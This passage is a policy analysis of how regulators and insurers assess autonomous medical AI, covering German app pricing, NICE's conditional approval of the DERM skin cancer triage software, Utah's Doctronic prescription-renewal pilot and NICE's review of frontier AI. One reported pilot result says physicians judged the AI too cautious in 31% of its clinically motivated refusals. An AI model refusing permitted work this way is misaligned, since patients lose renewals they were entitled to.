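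On symptoms alone, this is a decent argument for leaving the psychotherapists out and giving their time to other patients. But the app rules did not require that third group. A maker could have tested only the unguided course against a waiting list, and most makers did something similar.

### Prices during the trial year

An app's maker sets its price for the first year. For the 40 apps that now have a negotiated price, the average fell from €552 to €227. The negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month. But provisional listings last 20 months on average, so insurers usually keep paying the higher price and claim the difference back later.

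GKV-Spitzenverband estimates that insurers have paid €119 million above the negotiated level, out of about €400 million spent on apps. They cannot recover the €56 million of this that they paid in the apps' first years. They can in principle reclaim the other €63 million, but nine makers had reported insolvency by the end of 2025. The worst case is sinCephalea, a migraine app. BfArM removed it from the list after 24 months because the agency saw no proof of benefit, but a court ordered the app relisted while the maker contested the decision, and insurers went on paying €690 per prescription. The maker then entered insolvency proceedings, which put more than €10 million in refunds at risk.

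The insurers want to abolish provisional listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. In its reply to their previous annual report, the makers' association, SVDGV (2025), objected that makers can't charge whatever they like, because price caps apply from the start. This is only partly true, because the caps take effect only after an app has passed 2,000 uses, and they are calculated from the makers' own prices. Apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt from the caps, which is odd if AI's benefits are uncertain.

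The makers' better argument is about access. They point out that even a provisional listing requires early data suggesting a benefit, and that almost all makers then run randomised trials. They also cite Germany's scheme for nursing-care apps, which has no trial year. Its law dates from 2021, but no such app had reached patients by spring 2025. The makers blame unrealistic procedures in general, so the missing trial year may be only part of the reason. BVMed, the medical device makers' association, adds that the insurers count the cost of apps but not the possible savings from fewer doctor's appointments and less sick leave.

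Both sides have a point, and they could partly settle the dispute by keeping the trial year but no longer letting makers set their own price during it. Insurers could pay about €227 from the start while makers still gathered evidence in ordinary use. Small companies would find it harder to finance their trials, but makers of apps that failed would keep less of the insurers' money. Insurers paid €7.5 million in the first year for the 16 removed apps, with no right to a refund.

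Negotiated app prices also depend much less on benefit than AMNOG prices do. All 40 are between €185 and €260. The Selfapy depression course costs €217, while deprexis, another depression programme, costs €228, although its two trials found improvements of only 0.39 and 0.57 standard deviations. The trials used different questionnaires, and bias may have inflated any of the results. The makers' association is itself lobbying for prices that reflect therapeutic benefit, according to Lobbyregister's *Einführung einer fairen und wertbasierten Vergütung für digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA)* (2025).

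From 2026, part of each negotiated price is supposed to depend on results. Makers will have to report how much patients use their apps, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. Insurers and makers both call this bureaucracy without insight. They are probably right that the data won't provide insight, because it will cover only people who use the apps, just as Medicare's defibrillator registry covers only people who received the device.

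### The EU's joint assessments

Part of the German comparison now takes place at the European level. Since January 2025, a 2021 EU regulation has required a joint clinical assessment of new cancer drugs and gene and cell therapies. Rare-disease drugs follow in 2028 and all other new drugs in 2030. The G-BA must consider the findings, but it still grades the added benefit itself.

Few AI devices are likely to get such an assessment. The European Commission selects devices only from certain high-risk groups on which an expert panel has already given an opinion, mainly implants, devices that deliver or remove drugs, and the highest-risk laboratory tests. The use of AI counts in favour of selection, but only for devices in those groups. An AI-controlled infusion pump could qualify, but software that reads mammograms or retinal photographs normally could not, however autonomous it is.

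Assessors would often have little evidence to work with anyway. *Suitability of the Current Health Technology Assessment of Innovative Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices*, by Farah, Borget and colleagues, cites a review in which only 9% of studies of AI devices evaluated safety.

### Permission, reimbursement or price

A comparative test for autonomous AI could therefore control reimbursement or price, not only permission to sell. If it controlled reimbursement, as with health apps, hospitals could still use the software, but insurers would stop paying for it if the manufacturer never proved an advantage. If it controlled price, as under AMNOG, insurers would pay for an unproven autonomous version, but no more than for the supervised one.

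Wieseler and her colleagues want comparisons with standard treatment to be compulsory by the date a drug enters the market, which would bring the system closer to a test for permission. The price test for drugs has the advantage of limiting the damage from a mistaken verdict. If the G-BA wrongly finds no added benefit, the company loses money, but patients can usually still get the drug.

The price test works less well for software that saves labour. Suppose advisory software costs €10 a scan and the radiologist's reading costs €20, while the autonomous version costs €15 and needs no radiologist. Switching saves the hospital €15 a scan. If the supplier fails to prove an advantage and has to match the advisory software's €10 price, switching saves €20, so failing the test makes the autonomous version more attractive to the hospital. This is much less of a problem with drugs, because the doctor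 who prescribes them doesn't keep the savings.

Officials could include the radiologist's time in the comparator's cost and let the supplier charge up to €30. At €30, the hospital would have no financial reason to switch, but the supplier could offer a small discount and still keep most of the savings on wages. In either case, the price would not limit the use of software that might be worse for patients.

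Withholding reimbursement is more effective, provided the hospital depends on the insurer's money. If the insurer pays for a reading only when a radiologist has looked at the image, a hospital that leaves readings to AI alone saves on wages but loses the fees. Outside medicine, a company that replaces its own staff with an AI agent usually pays for the agent itself, so no insurer can withhold payment.

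The rules for health apps also vary the test by risk, and rules for AI autonomy could usefully do the same. Makers of low-risk apps can earn money while they collect evidence, but makers of higher-risk apps need the evidence first. Similarly, during a trial, a hospital might let software file normal wrist X-rays without a person reading them, and insurers would pay the same price as for software that only advises. But software that rules out cancer would need its comparison before anyone relied on it.

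## DERM: an NHS assessment of autonomous skin cancer triage

England already lets hospitals rely on software to rule out skin cancer while the comparison is still under way. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by Skin Analytics, examines photographs of suspicious moles and other skin lesions. It can discharge a patient from the NHS's urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the photographs.

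The case for DERM starts with a shortage of dermatologists. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), the guidance that allows DERM's use, reports that British dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. A 2021 review found 659 consultant dermatologists in England and 159 vacancies. The NHS aims to give urgent patients an answer within 28 days, but NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that about 120,000 of more than 650,000 waited longer in 2023–24.

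### What the software decides

A trained member of staff photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM assigns the lesion to one of seven categories, from melanoma to benign, choosing the most serious if it has features of several. Patients with a benign result leave the urgent pathway and receive advice on when to seek help again. An NHS dermatologist reviews the pictures of any lesion that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. DERM can therefore clear a patient by itself but can't decide on treatment. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway don't qualify for DERM, for example because they are covered by hair or on the palm of the hand.

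Skin Analytics also sells DERM with a second read, in which a dermatologist checks every lesion that the software would discharge. DERM costs £30 per referral, and a second read by the company's own dermatologist adds £17. A fair test of autonomy requires the same model at two levels of autonomy, and hospitals can buy DERM at both.

### Accuracy against two comparators

NICE named two comparators. One is teledermatology, in which dermatologists review pictures remotely. The NHS added it to the urgent pathway in 2022. The other is the traditional face-to-face appointment. One study compared DERM, without a second read, with each:

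| Comparator | Measure | DERM alone | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote review | Sensitivity | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Remote review | Specificity | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Face to face | Sensitivity | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| Face to face | Specificity | 45.0% | 77.4% |

DERM missed slightly more cancers than dermatologists reviewing remotely in one study, and slightly fewer than dermatologists who saw the patient in another. Neither study tested whether the methods were equivalent. NICE's committee concluded from the overlapping confidence intervals that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, but this doesn't show that it was as sensitive. The remote-review percentages are consistent with a study of about 67 cancers, of which DERM missed four and the dermatologists two. If the two results came from separate groups of that size, DERM's sensitivity could be anywhere from about ten percentage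 points lower to four points higher, and it would have failed a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin.

A co-author of the remote-review study defended it in NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document*, a collection of comments on the draft guidance. The co-author wrote that the study was meant to test specificity, and that a study big enough to settle sensitivity might be neither ethical nor affordable. To rule out a drop of more than three percentage points from a sensitivity of 95%, a trial with two separate groups would need roughly 830 cancers in each, or about 14,000 referrals per group. The NHS receives the combined total of 28,000 urgent skin referrals in a little over two weeks. The hard part would be following up discharged patients to find the cancers that each method missed, which the Swedish mammography trial managed with more than 100,000 women.

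DERM has much lower specificity than face-to-face care. Of 940 people without cancer, it would clear 423, while a dermatologist seeing them in person would clear 728. But the dermatologist has to see all 940, whereas the 423 cleared by DERM take up no dermatologist's time, so even a mediocre specificity can be useful for triage. The study may also have favoured the dermatologists, because it treated a single dermatologist's diagnosis as correct for any lesion that wasn't biopsied.

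### Why value for money stayed open

Skin Analytics complained that NICE had misunderstood where DERM fits in the care pathway. DERM comes before remote review, and the hospital's dermatologists still review the cases it flags. When it clears a patient, it saves a remote review and any appointment that review would have led to.

The number of appointments saved depends on how often remote reviewers correctly clear people without cancer, which is very uncertain. Estimates of this rate, called specificity, range from 35% at sites that piloted DERM to 84.3% in a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies.

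In a hypothetical group of 1,000 referrals, 940 people do not have cancer. The company's economic model uses a specificity of 42% for DERM, so DERM clears about 395 of them. If remote reviewers have a specificity of 35%, they would have sent 257 of those 395 for further assessment. If their specificity is 84.3%, they would have sent only 62. If a remote review costs £20 and a further appointment £150 (both prices are invented), DERM saves about £46,000 in the first case and £17,000 in the second. The software costs £30,000, so with the same accuracy, DERM either pays for itself or loses £13,000, depending on how well the dermatologists perform. This assumes that the patients DERM clears are no easier for remote reviewers to clear than other people without cancer. If they are easier, DERM saves less.

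Unity Insights, a consultancy that evaluated DERM at NHS sites with the University of Surrey, called this "highly unfair and anti-innovatory", arguing that NICE was penalising a new technology for the lack of evidence about current practice. It also argued that the Cochrane figure can't be right for the NHS, because hospitals discharge far more people after face-to-face appointments than reviewers that accurate would send to those appointments.

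Unity has a point, since a supplier can't be responsible for the NHS's failure to measure its own dermatologists. But a head-to-head study measures both DERM and the dermatologists. The remote-review study did this at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, which has run its service since 2017, and found that the reviewers' specificity was 71.9%. A few more such studies, at less experienced hospitals, would have given NICE much of the information it needed.

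### With or without a second read

NICE's external assessors used figures from another consultancy, Edge Health, to estimate that a second read raises DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If 60 of 1,000 referrals are cancers, DERM finds 57 alone and about 59 with a second read. To find those two extra cancers, dermatologists have to check every lesion that the software would discharge. That means about 400 lesions if DERM's specificity is 42% and about 690 if it is 73.3%, or between 220 and 380 readings for each extra cancer.

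Unity's evaluation allows a rough check on this estimate. Second readers overturned 36% of DERM's discharges, and seven of the 754 patients they sent on for further review had cancer. If those 754 made up the 36%, there were about 2,100 second reads, or 300 per cancer found. At £17 each, they cost about £5,100 per cancer. At £25,000 per QALY, second reading is worth the cost if finding the cancer sooner adds at least a fifth of a QALY, about eleven weeks in full health. That seems likely for a melanoma but doubtful for a basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads.

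The £17 leaves out the cost of the patients whom second readers send back. In a study at two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the software's discharges. Out of 400 discharges, that would return 160 to 200 people to the hospital's dermatologists and lose nearly half of the time saved. Many of them didn't need to go back. In Unity's evaluation, hospital dermatologists discharged 41% of the overturned cases after another remote review.

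A second read therefore makes DERM safer but removes much of the reason for buying it. NHS England admitted in its comments that DERM with a second read may be no more efficient than an ordinary remote clinic. Dermatologists' time is scarce, and the 300 readings needed to find one cancer take up time they could give to patients on the routine waiting list. According to Skin Analytics, at least a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas (another dangerous skin cancer) are found outside the urgent pathway. A hospital manager would most want to know whether dermatologists would find more cancers by checking DERM's discharges or by seeing routine patients sooner, but nobody has worked this out.

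### From "more research" to conditional use

NICE reviewed DERM through early value assessment, a quick process for technologies that might meet an unmet need. A NICE committee decides whether the NHS can use a product while evidence is still being collected. In its August draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), the committee decided against this for DERM and called for more research first. Hospitals could use DERM only with money from the company, research funds or other sources outside the core NHS budget. The company's data put DERM's sensitivity for melanoma at 95%, so the committee warned that it could wrongly discharge one melanoma in 20. The committee also asked for research comparing DERM with and without review by a health professional.

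The committee's lay members wanted suspicious lesions examined face to face and worried most about use without a second read. They thought that patients might not trust an all-clear from software and would go back to their GP. NHS England replied that 99.95% of patients at one trust using DERM autonomously had consented to it. But those patients would have had to join another waiting list if they refused, so their consent is weak evidence that they preferred DERM to a dermatologist. Unity found that patients were very satisfied, but most had been told that a dermatologist would look at their pictures too, so their satisfaction is evidence for the supervised version.

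Dermatologists disagreed about DERM. The British Association of Dermatologists saw no evidence that it adds anything to a well-established remote service, and feared that a "quick-check" by AI would lead more worried people to see their GPs. Clinical experts told the committee that DERM recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion. A patient with a painful inflammatory condition might therefore leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis and join the routine queue, where a dermatologist would still have to see them. If this happened to enough patients, DERM would shift dermatologists' work to the routine queue without reducing it.

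Others thought the committee was holding DERM to a standard that dermatologists don't meet. A clinician at a trust that had put more than 12,000 patients through the DERM pathway reported six missed cancers in over two years, but knew of 18 missed or delayed diagnoses on the trust's other pathways in eight months. These figures are anecdotal, the number of patients on the other pathways is missing, and the counts exclude any missed cancers that haven't been found yet. Even so, they make it hard to assume that existing care is safe.

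Objectors then complained to a resolution panel, which decides whether NICE has broken its own procedures. The panel found that the committee hadn't followed the framework for early value assessment, which required it to weigh patients' views, the likely benefits and risks, and ways to reduce the risks. The panel said the committee would have recommended DERM if it had followed the framework. NICE changed the recommendation, so hospitals can use DERM for three years from 1 May 2025 and pay for it from core NHS funds.

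The panel overstated the evidence on accuracy. The committee had found "no evidence to suggest" that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but the panel listed as a finding that DERM "would not miss more cancers" than they do. Two small studies without an equivalence test can support the first statement but not the second. The panel's decision may still be right, because it can be reasonable to accept some uncertainty for a limited period if the likely benefit is large, but the panel should have stated that uncertainty explicitly.

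### What hospitals have to do in the meantime

The company must confirm each year that the evidence is being collected, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if it isn't. The 2025 list of missing evidence includes how DERM within a remote service compares with the remote service alone. It no longer includes the draft's comparison of DERM with and without professional review, although the committee still wanted to know how each approach affects dermatologists' workload. In March 2026 NICE updated the plan for collecting evidence and left its recommendations unchanged.

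NHS England advises each hospital to consider starting with a second read and moving to autonomous use once it is confident in how the service runs. The second-read period could supply the missing comparison cheaply. Each site would record how many cancers its second readers caught, and how many appointments they caused, before it stopped using them. NHS England doesn't set a numerical threshold for switching.

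It also suggests recording dermatologists' workload before and after a hospital adopts DERM. This comparison is weak if the hospital introduces remote review at the same time. Unity found that waiting times had improved at the sites it studied, but had difficulty separating DERM's contribution from that of remote review in general. A deadline for evidence can easily pass with the main questions still unanswered, as happened with England's Cancer Drugs Fund.

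For patients with black or brown skin, a health professional has to review the pictures throughout the three years. DERM had found all 27 cancers among 1,981 lesions in this group, but a system that misses one cancer in ten would still find all 27 about 6% of the time. Skin Analytics argued that excluding these patients would worsen an existing inequality, since 49% of Black patients with skin cancer are diagnosed through the urgent pathway, compared with 67% of White patients. The review avoids that by letting them use the service with more protection, and it adds little work because they make up only 3% to 4% of patients. Requiring supervision only where the evidence is limited seems a better rule than requiring it for everyone or for nobody.

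### Comparing AI with care as it is

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, argues in *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026) that health regulators examine the harm a new technology might do but neglect the harm that continues without it. The institute calls this "comparative distortion" and would say that the first draft made this common mistake. It wants regulators to judge each technology by its benefit and added risk relative to current practice, including where current practice is no care at all. Kenya, for example, has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people.

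The argument is right about harm from delay, and HTA already reflects much of it, because NICE's comparators are supposed to be established practice. It is weaker as an argument for autonomy, because a reasonably accurate system at any level of autonomy looks good compared with no care. The unmet need shows that patients should get the software. To justify giving it to them without a doctor, somebody also has to show that the supervised version isn't available or would reach too few people.

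This is easy to show in Kenya, which has one radiologist for every 230,000 people, so requiring a radiologist to check each X-ray would leave most X-rays unread. It is harder to show in England, where a supervised version already exists. The company employs dermatologists to do a second read, which costs £17. They probably couldn't cover every urgent referral without taking dermatologists from other patients, but hospitals can check this by measuring workload.

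The argument also depends on the time saved reaching the patients who are waiting. NICE's committee doubted this, asking whether DERM would only move people from the urgent queue to the routine one. The institute itself wants more scrutiny for high-risk uses such as autonomous diagnosis, with regulators independent of government and close monitoring after approval. Its position is therefore compatible with a comparative test for autonomy, provided that regulators also consider the harm of waiting for its result.

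### Prescription renewals in Utah

The US state of Utah is moving towards autonomy in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, and Deseret News (2026) reported the start of the 12-month pilot in January. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

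In February 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US body that evaluates digital health products, published a scale of autonomy for prescribing. Its example is medication for high blood pressure.

| Level | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | AI displays readings; the clinician decides | Randomised trials (levels 1 and 2): better adherence to guidelines, modest falls in blood pressure |
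| 2. Semi-autonomous | AI recommends a change; the clinician must approve it | As for level 1 |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | AI changes the dose; clinicians step in only if a safety limit is crossed | Pilots of lifestyle coaching, not prescribing |
| 4. Full autonomy | AI starts and changes prescriptions alone | None; no such product has FDA clearance |

PHTI suggests that the trials at levels 1 and 2 help support a move to levels 3 and 4. The trials show that the software's advice can be good. But a clinician in every trial could reject bad advice, so the trials can't show what happens when nobody rejects it.

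Doctronic's task is easier than treating blood pressure, since it never starts a drug or changes a dose. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks a prescription database for more recent prescriptions. The system then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is working. Complicated cases go to a physician. It covers 191 common drugs, excluding controlled substances and injections.

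The pilot has three phases. In the first, which is level 2 on PHTI's scale, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, physicians review renewals soon after the AI has issued them. In the third, they check only a random sample. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, says the first phase covers 250 patients and the second another 1,000, while Dinsmore, a law firm, describes the first as 250 renewals for each class of drug. The state receives monthly reports and can end the pilot at any time.

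On 20 April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The board complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't help decide when the second should begin.

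Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Counting approval by either physician, agreement rose to 97%. This method could only raise the figure, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. Per 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed about 65 prescriptions that the first physician questioned, including about 22 that neither physician approved. When the AI declined to renew for clinical reasons, physicians thought it too cautious 31% of the time.

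The physicians work for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the state has started an independent review. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of benefit were planned for later phases.

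The only comparator Utah required was the physicians' opinion of each decision. The agreement doesn't call for a comparison group of patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way, so the pilot can't show whether AI renewals lead more people to keep taking their medicine, the main benefit Doctronic promises. The company's application cited a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those were urgent-care consultations, not renewals.

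Utah is stricter than England about supervision, since it requires a physician's approval in the first phase, while NHS England only asks hospitals to consider a second read. Utah is much less strict about proof of advantage, even though its first phase provides the supervised alternative, the same AI with a physician's approval added. If approval takes ten minutes, removing the physician gains patients almost nothing, but if it takes three days, some of them will run out of pills. The state could measure the benefit of removing prior approval by randomly assigning patients in the later phases to renewal with or without it, and recording how long each group waits, how many in each miss doses and how many come to harm.

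## Frontier AI at NICE: assessing a system that keeps changing

DERM runs a fixed algorithm, so evidence about it stays relevant for as long as hospitals use that version. Products built on general-purpose AI models, like those behind chatbots, can change repeatedly after a hospital buys them. NICE asked its Decision Support Unit, a group of university researchers based in Sheffield, how to assess such products. The unit's *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies (‘Frontier AI’)* explains that NICE's earlier AI assessments had typically dealt with fixed algorithms.

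In *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment*, published in February 2026, Hill, Pulsford and colleagues reviewed 37 documents, about half of them guidance or policy papers. They found little research on what frontier AI does for patients, so their recommendations depend heavily on their own judgement.

### An assistant inside patient records

For HTA, Hill and colleagues define "frontier AI" as AI whose effects on care, costs and risk depend on how a hospital sets it up and oversees it, and which can change in meaningful ways once in use. This differs from the term's usual meaning, which is the most capable general-purpose models. AI that fits their definition behaves "less like a fixed product and more like an evolving service". A program that only checks chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung, and rarely changes, would not normally count.

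Their main example is an assistant built into electronic patient records. Epic, a large supplier of record systems, already offers tools that summarise a patient's history and draft notes. Two hospitals could buy an assistant with the same name but give it different levels of autonomy. One might require clinicians to review, edit and sign everything it writes, while the other might let it fill in parts of the record and trigger further steps in the patient's care unless somebody overrides it. On the five-level scale of autonomy described earlier, clinicians are approvers in the first hospital and close to observers in the second.

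### Evidence decay

The supplier can replace the underlying model, change which documents the assistant searches, rewrite its standing instructions, loosen its safety limits or change how suggestions appear on the screen. Hospitals can make some of these changes themselves, and none of the changes requires a new version number.

Hill and colleagues call the result evidence decay. A good study gradually stops being a guide to current practice because the system it tested is no longer in use. Evidence about drugs ages too, as new treatments arrive and doctors treat different patients, but the drug itself stays the same.

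Suppose a supplier updates the assistant every month, and each update has a 5% chance of changing its behaviour enough to matter. The chance that nothing important has changed is 54% after one year and 16% after three. NICE gave hospitals three years to collect evidence on DERM. Agents are now improving so fast that a three-year study of an assistant could easily produce results about a system that nobody uses any more.

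Many updates will be improvements, and requiring a new trial for each one would keep patients on the worse version while hospitals waited. But an update can improve most of the assistant's notes while making those for one group of patients worse, so somebody has to check each update.

NICE has had trouble reassessing even technologies that don't change. It often used to promise in its guidance that a review would follow after a set period, but Hill and colleagues say that these reviews seldom took place. When the new evidence is supposed to come from routine hospital records, an analyst has to spend a good deal of time searching before anyone knows whether it exists.

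### What to compare the assistant with

Many studies of AI compare one algorithm with another or test algorithms on old data, so they don't show what the NHS would gain. The problem extends beyond frontier AI. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) found that the most common evidence gap NICE classed as essential was effectiveness, either compared with standard care or over a long enough period (15 cases, or 56%).

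An assistant is also hard to assess because it rearranges work. A doctor who used to write notes now checks them. If the assistant also suggests next steps, the doctor may order more tests, which gives the laboratory more work. A study that timed only the note-writing would miss most of this, so Hill and colleagues want assessors to compare whole ways of working.

Current practice may already include AI. Hill and colleagues cite a Canadian report that some clinicians use general-purpose AI tools without their employer's approval. In a hospital where this happens, the realistic alternative to an approved assistant is doctors pasting notes into chatbots they chose themselves, so comparing the assistant with no AI would not reflect the hospital's actual options.

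Hill and colleagues want assessors to justify the comparator at the scoping stage. They give three examples of possible comparisons: AI-supported practice against standard care, AI-supported practice against existing digital tools, and a redesigned service against the current one. These are sensible, but they leave out comparing an AI assistant with the same assistant given fewer permissions, which would isolate the effect of autonomy.

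### The clinician and the AI as one intervention

Clinicians may trust an AI assistant when it is wrong, or lose skills they no longer practise. Hill and colleagues therefore recommend that NICE assess the person and the AI together. Where a system can act with little prompting, NICE could require the supplier to state which tasks the system performs alone and which ones a person has to confirm. Assessors would also look at training, how the screen shows uncertainty, and how often clinicians override the assistant.

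This affects how to count benefits. If the assistant saves a doctor four minutes of typing but the doctor spends three minutes checking its work, the net saving is one minute. Hill and colleagues want suppliers to start from that net figure, show how the saved time is used (to shorten waits, for example), estimate the effect on patients' health, and carry the uncertainty through each step. A supplier who wants to remove the check could claim the other three minutes, but would also have to count the mistakes doctors used to catch by checking.

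Average accuracy is a poor measure of rare mistakes. Hill and colleagues discuss one study of 500 online urgent-care consultations in which several AI agents took the patient's history and proposed a diagnosis and treatment before a clinician reviewed the case. Even if none of the 500 had contained a dangerous error, the true rate could have been as high as six in 1,000. That uncertainty may be tolerable as long as a clinician reviews every case.

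### The remedies and how soon NICE could adopt them

Hill and colleagues make 12 recommendations and sort them by how easily NICE could adopt them. These bear most directly on autonomy:

| Recommendation | What it involves | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the comparator at the start | Say exactly which ways of working the study compares | High, near term |
| Assess the person and the AI together | Include training, checking and overrides | High, near term |
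| Tie guidance to a version, configuration and scope | Name the changes that will trigger a review | Moderate, needs piloting |
| Use conditional recommendations | Set monitoring requirements and stop criteria | Moderate, needs piloting |
| Specify the system in full | List its models, instructions, data sources, safety limits and human checks | Lower, longer term |
| Require a change plan | Say in advance how the supplier will test and report updates | Lower, longer term |

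The recommendations are in an awkward order. The middle group would tie NICE's guidance to a particular configuration, but the full specification of that configuration comes only in the last group, and NICE can't tie guidance to something nobody has specified. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that many of their other recommendations depend on the specification. NICE could start with a short version that records only what the assistant may do without approval, which hospitals ought to know already.

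Choosing which changes should trigger a review is also difficult. If every small change did, suppliers would have a reason to make changes without reporting them, but if hardly any did, the guidance would gradually become out of date. Hill and colleagues suggest that some changes should always prompt a review, including a new purpose or group of patients, a major new connection to other software, weaker or different safety measures, and a change in the degree of autonomy. Signs of trouble in use, such as new safety problems, would also prompt one. The supplier may not know that a hospital has changed what the assistant is allowed to do, so contracts would have to say who reports such changes.

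The change plan would cover updates between reviews. NICE would use it to see which changes to expect, but would not approve it. The plan matters most for small updates that each look harmless but together add up to a different system.

Stop criteria are the least developed of these ideas. In one example, hospitals could use a triage system if they monitored its errors, its fairness to different groups of patients and its effect on demand. Rising safety incidents would trigger a review, restrictions or withdrawal. Hill and colleagues don't say how large a rise would be enough, which leaves a lot of room for argument once a hospital relies on the system. NICE recommended nearly every drug that completed managed access in the Cancer Drugs Fund, so it would be wise to agree on that threshold before use begins. The hospital would also need a contract and a staffing plan that let it switch the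 system off.

NICE doesn't have to follow any of this, and the unit's project page has the report but no response from NICE. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026), published the same month as the report, lists forms that future guidance on AI could take, from technical documents for analysts to position statements on methods still in development. That month NICE also announced the first two topics for its National Healthtech Access Programme, one of which is a group of AI-assisted tools. The programme comes with a funding mandate like the one for medicines, so if a product changed after NICE recommended it, the NHS could have to pay for something NICE had never assessed.

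### From drafting orders to sending them

Suppose a hospital's assistant drafts orders for blood tests, scans and drugs, and a clinician approves each one. Then an administrator changes one setting, and the assistant starts sending the orders itself. The model, supplier and price stay the same.

Under Hill and colleagues' approach, a recommendation for the assistant that writes drafts for a clinician would not cover the one that sends them itself, because a change in autonomy is on the list of triggers for reassessment. The original intervention was an assistant working with a clinician, who is no longer involved. A study of how often the drafts were wrong still applies, but a study of how patients fared does not, because clinicians were correcting the drafts.

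The review's result would depend on the comparator. In these invented figures, the assistant gets nine orders in 1,000 wrong, and clinicians who check its drafts catch six of the nine:

| Way of working | Clinicians' time per 1,000 orders | Wrong orders sent |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician writes each order | 1,000 minutes | 12 |
| Assistant drafts, clinician approves | 250 minutes | 3 |
| Assistant sends | 0 minutes | 9 |

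Compared with clinicians writing their own orders, the sending assistant saves time and lets through fewer wrong orders. Compared with the drafting assistant, it saves 250 minutes but lets through six more wrong orders, so it saves about 42 minutes for each additional wrong order. If correcting a wrong order takes longer than that on average, the hospital loses time overall, even without counting harm to patients.

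Removing the approval step also makes later updates riskier. Suppose a faulty update doubles the assistant's errors from nine to 18 per 1,000. If clinicians still catch two-thirds of them, wrong orders sent rise from three to six. Without the clinicians, they rise from nine to 18. A hospital that removes the step therefore needs a stricter change plan, and probably a way to return quickly to the previous version.

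Evidence in favour of the approval step can also weaken over time. If clinicians get used to good drafts and catch only three of the nine errors, sending orders directly adds three wrong orders instead of six, and the time saved per added wrong order rises to 83 minutes. This is a good reason to measure what clinicians catch before deciding whether to keep the approval step.

The hospital already has much of the data it needs, because the record system can log every draft and correction. The log is imperfect, since clinicians change some drafts as a matter of taste and approve others that are wrong. A pharmacist or another doctor could review a random sample of approved orders to find those errors. The hospital could also start by removing the approval requirement only for orders where a mistake does little damage, such as repeat blood tests, and keep it for drugs.

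The sending assistant is a new intervention, although its technology is not entirely new, so it needs a fresh comparison with the drafting version. Most of the evidence for that comparison comes from the months when clinicians were approving the drafts.

### Planned changes in the United States

American device regulators already use change plans. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise some future changes to a device when it authorises the device itself. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan will probably need one.

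In a hypothetical example from an earlier version of the guidance, issued in December 2024, a manufacturer plans to retrain patient-monitoring software to give fewer false alarms. The retrained software may be slightly less sensitive than the original device, but only within a fixed margin. Measuring from the original stops small losses in sensitivity from adding up over a series of updates.

In another example, software helps primary care staff diagnose skin lesions. The manufacturer can extend it to new smartphones if the plan covers them and their cameras meet the standard. It can't release a version for patients without a new application, because patients using the software themselves would bring risks the plan doesn't address. Sending orders instead of drafting them is a similar change. Changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use, so if that use is to prepare orders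 for a clinician's approval, a plan almost certainly couldn't cover removing the approval.

The same change might turn unregulated software into a medical device. In 2026 the FDA relaxed its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review independently, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. The National Law Review describes one example from the new guidance, software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a clinician to consider. An assistant that orders the antibiotic itself would presumably lose the exemption, because no clinician would review the recommendation first.

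Most manufacturers of AI devices did not use change plans from 2023 to 2025, according to research by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues, described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The plans suit a manufacturer that controls its own model, but the maker of a hospital assistant may rent its model from another company, which can update it for reasons unrelated to hospitals.

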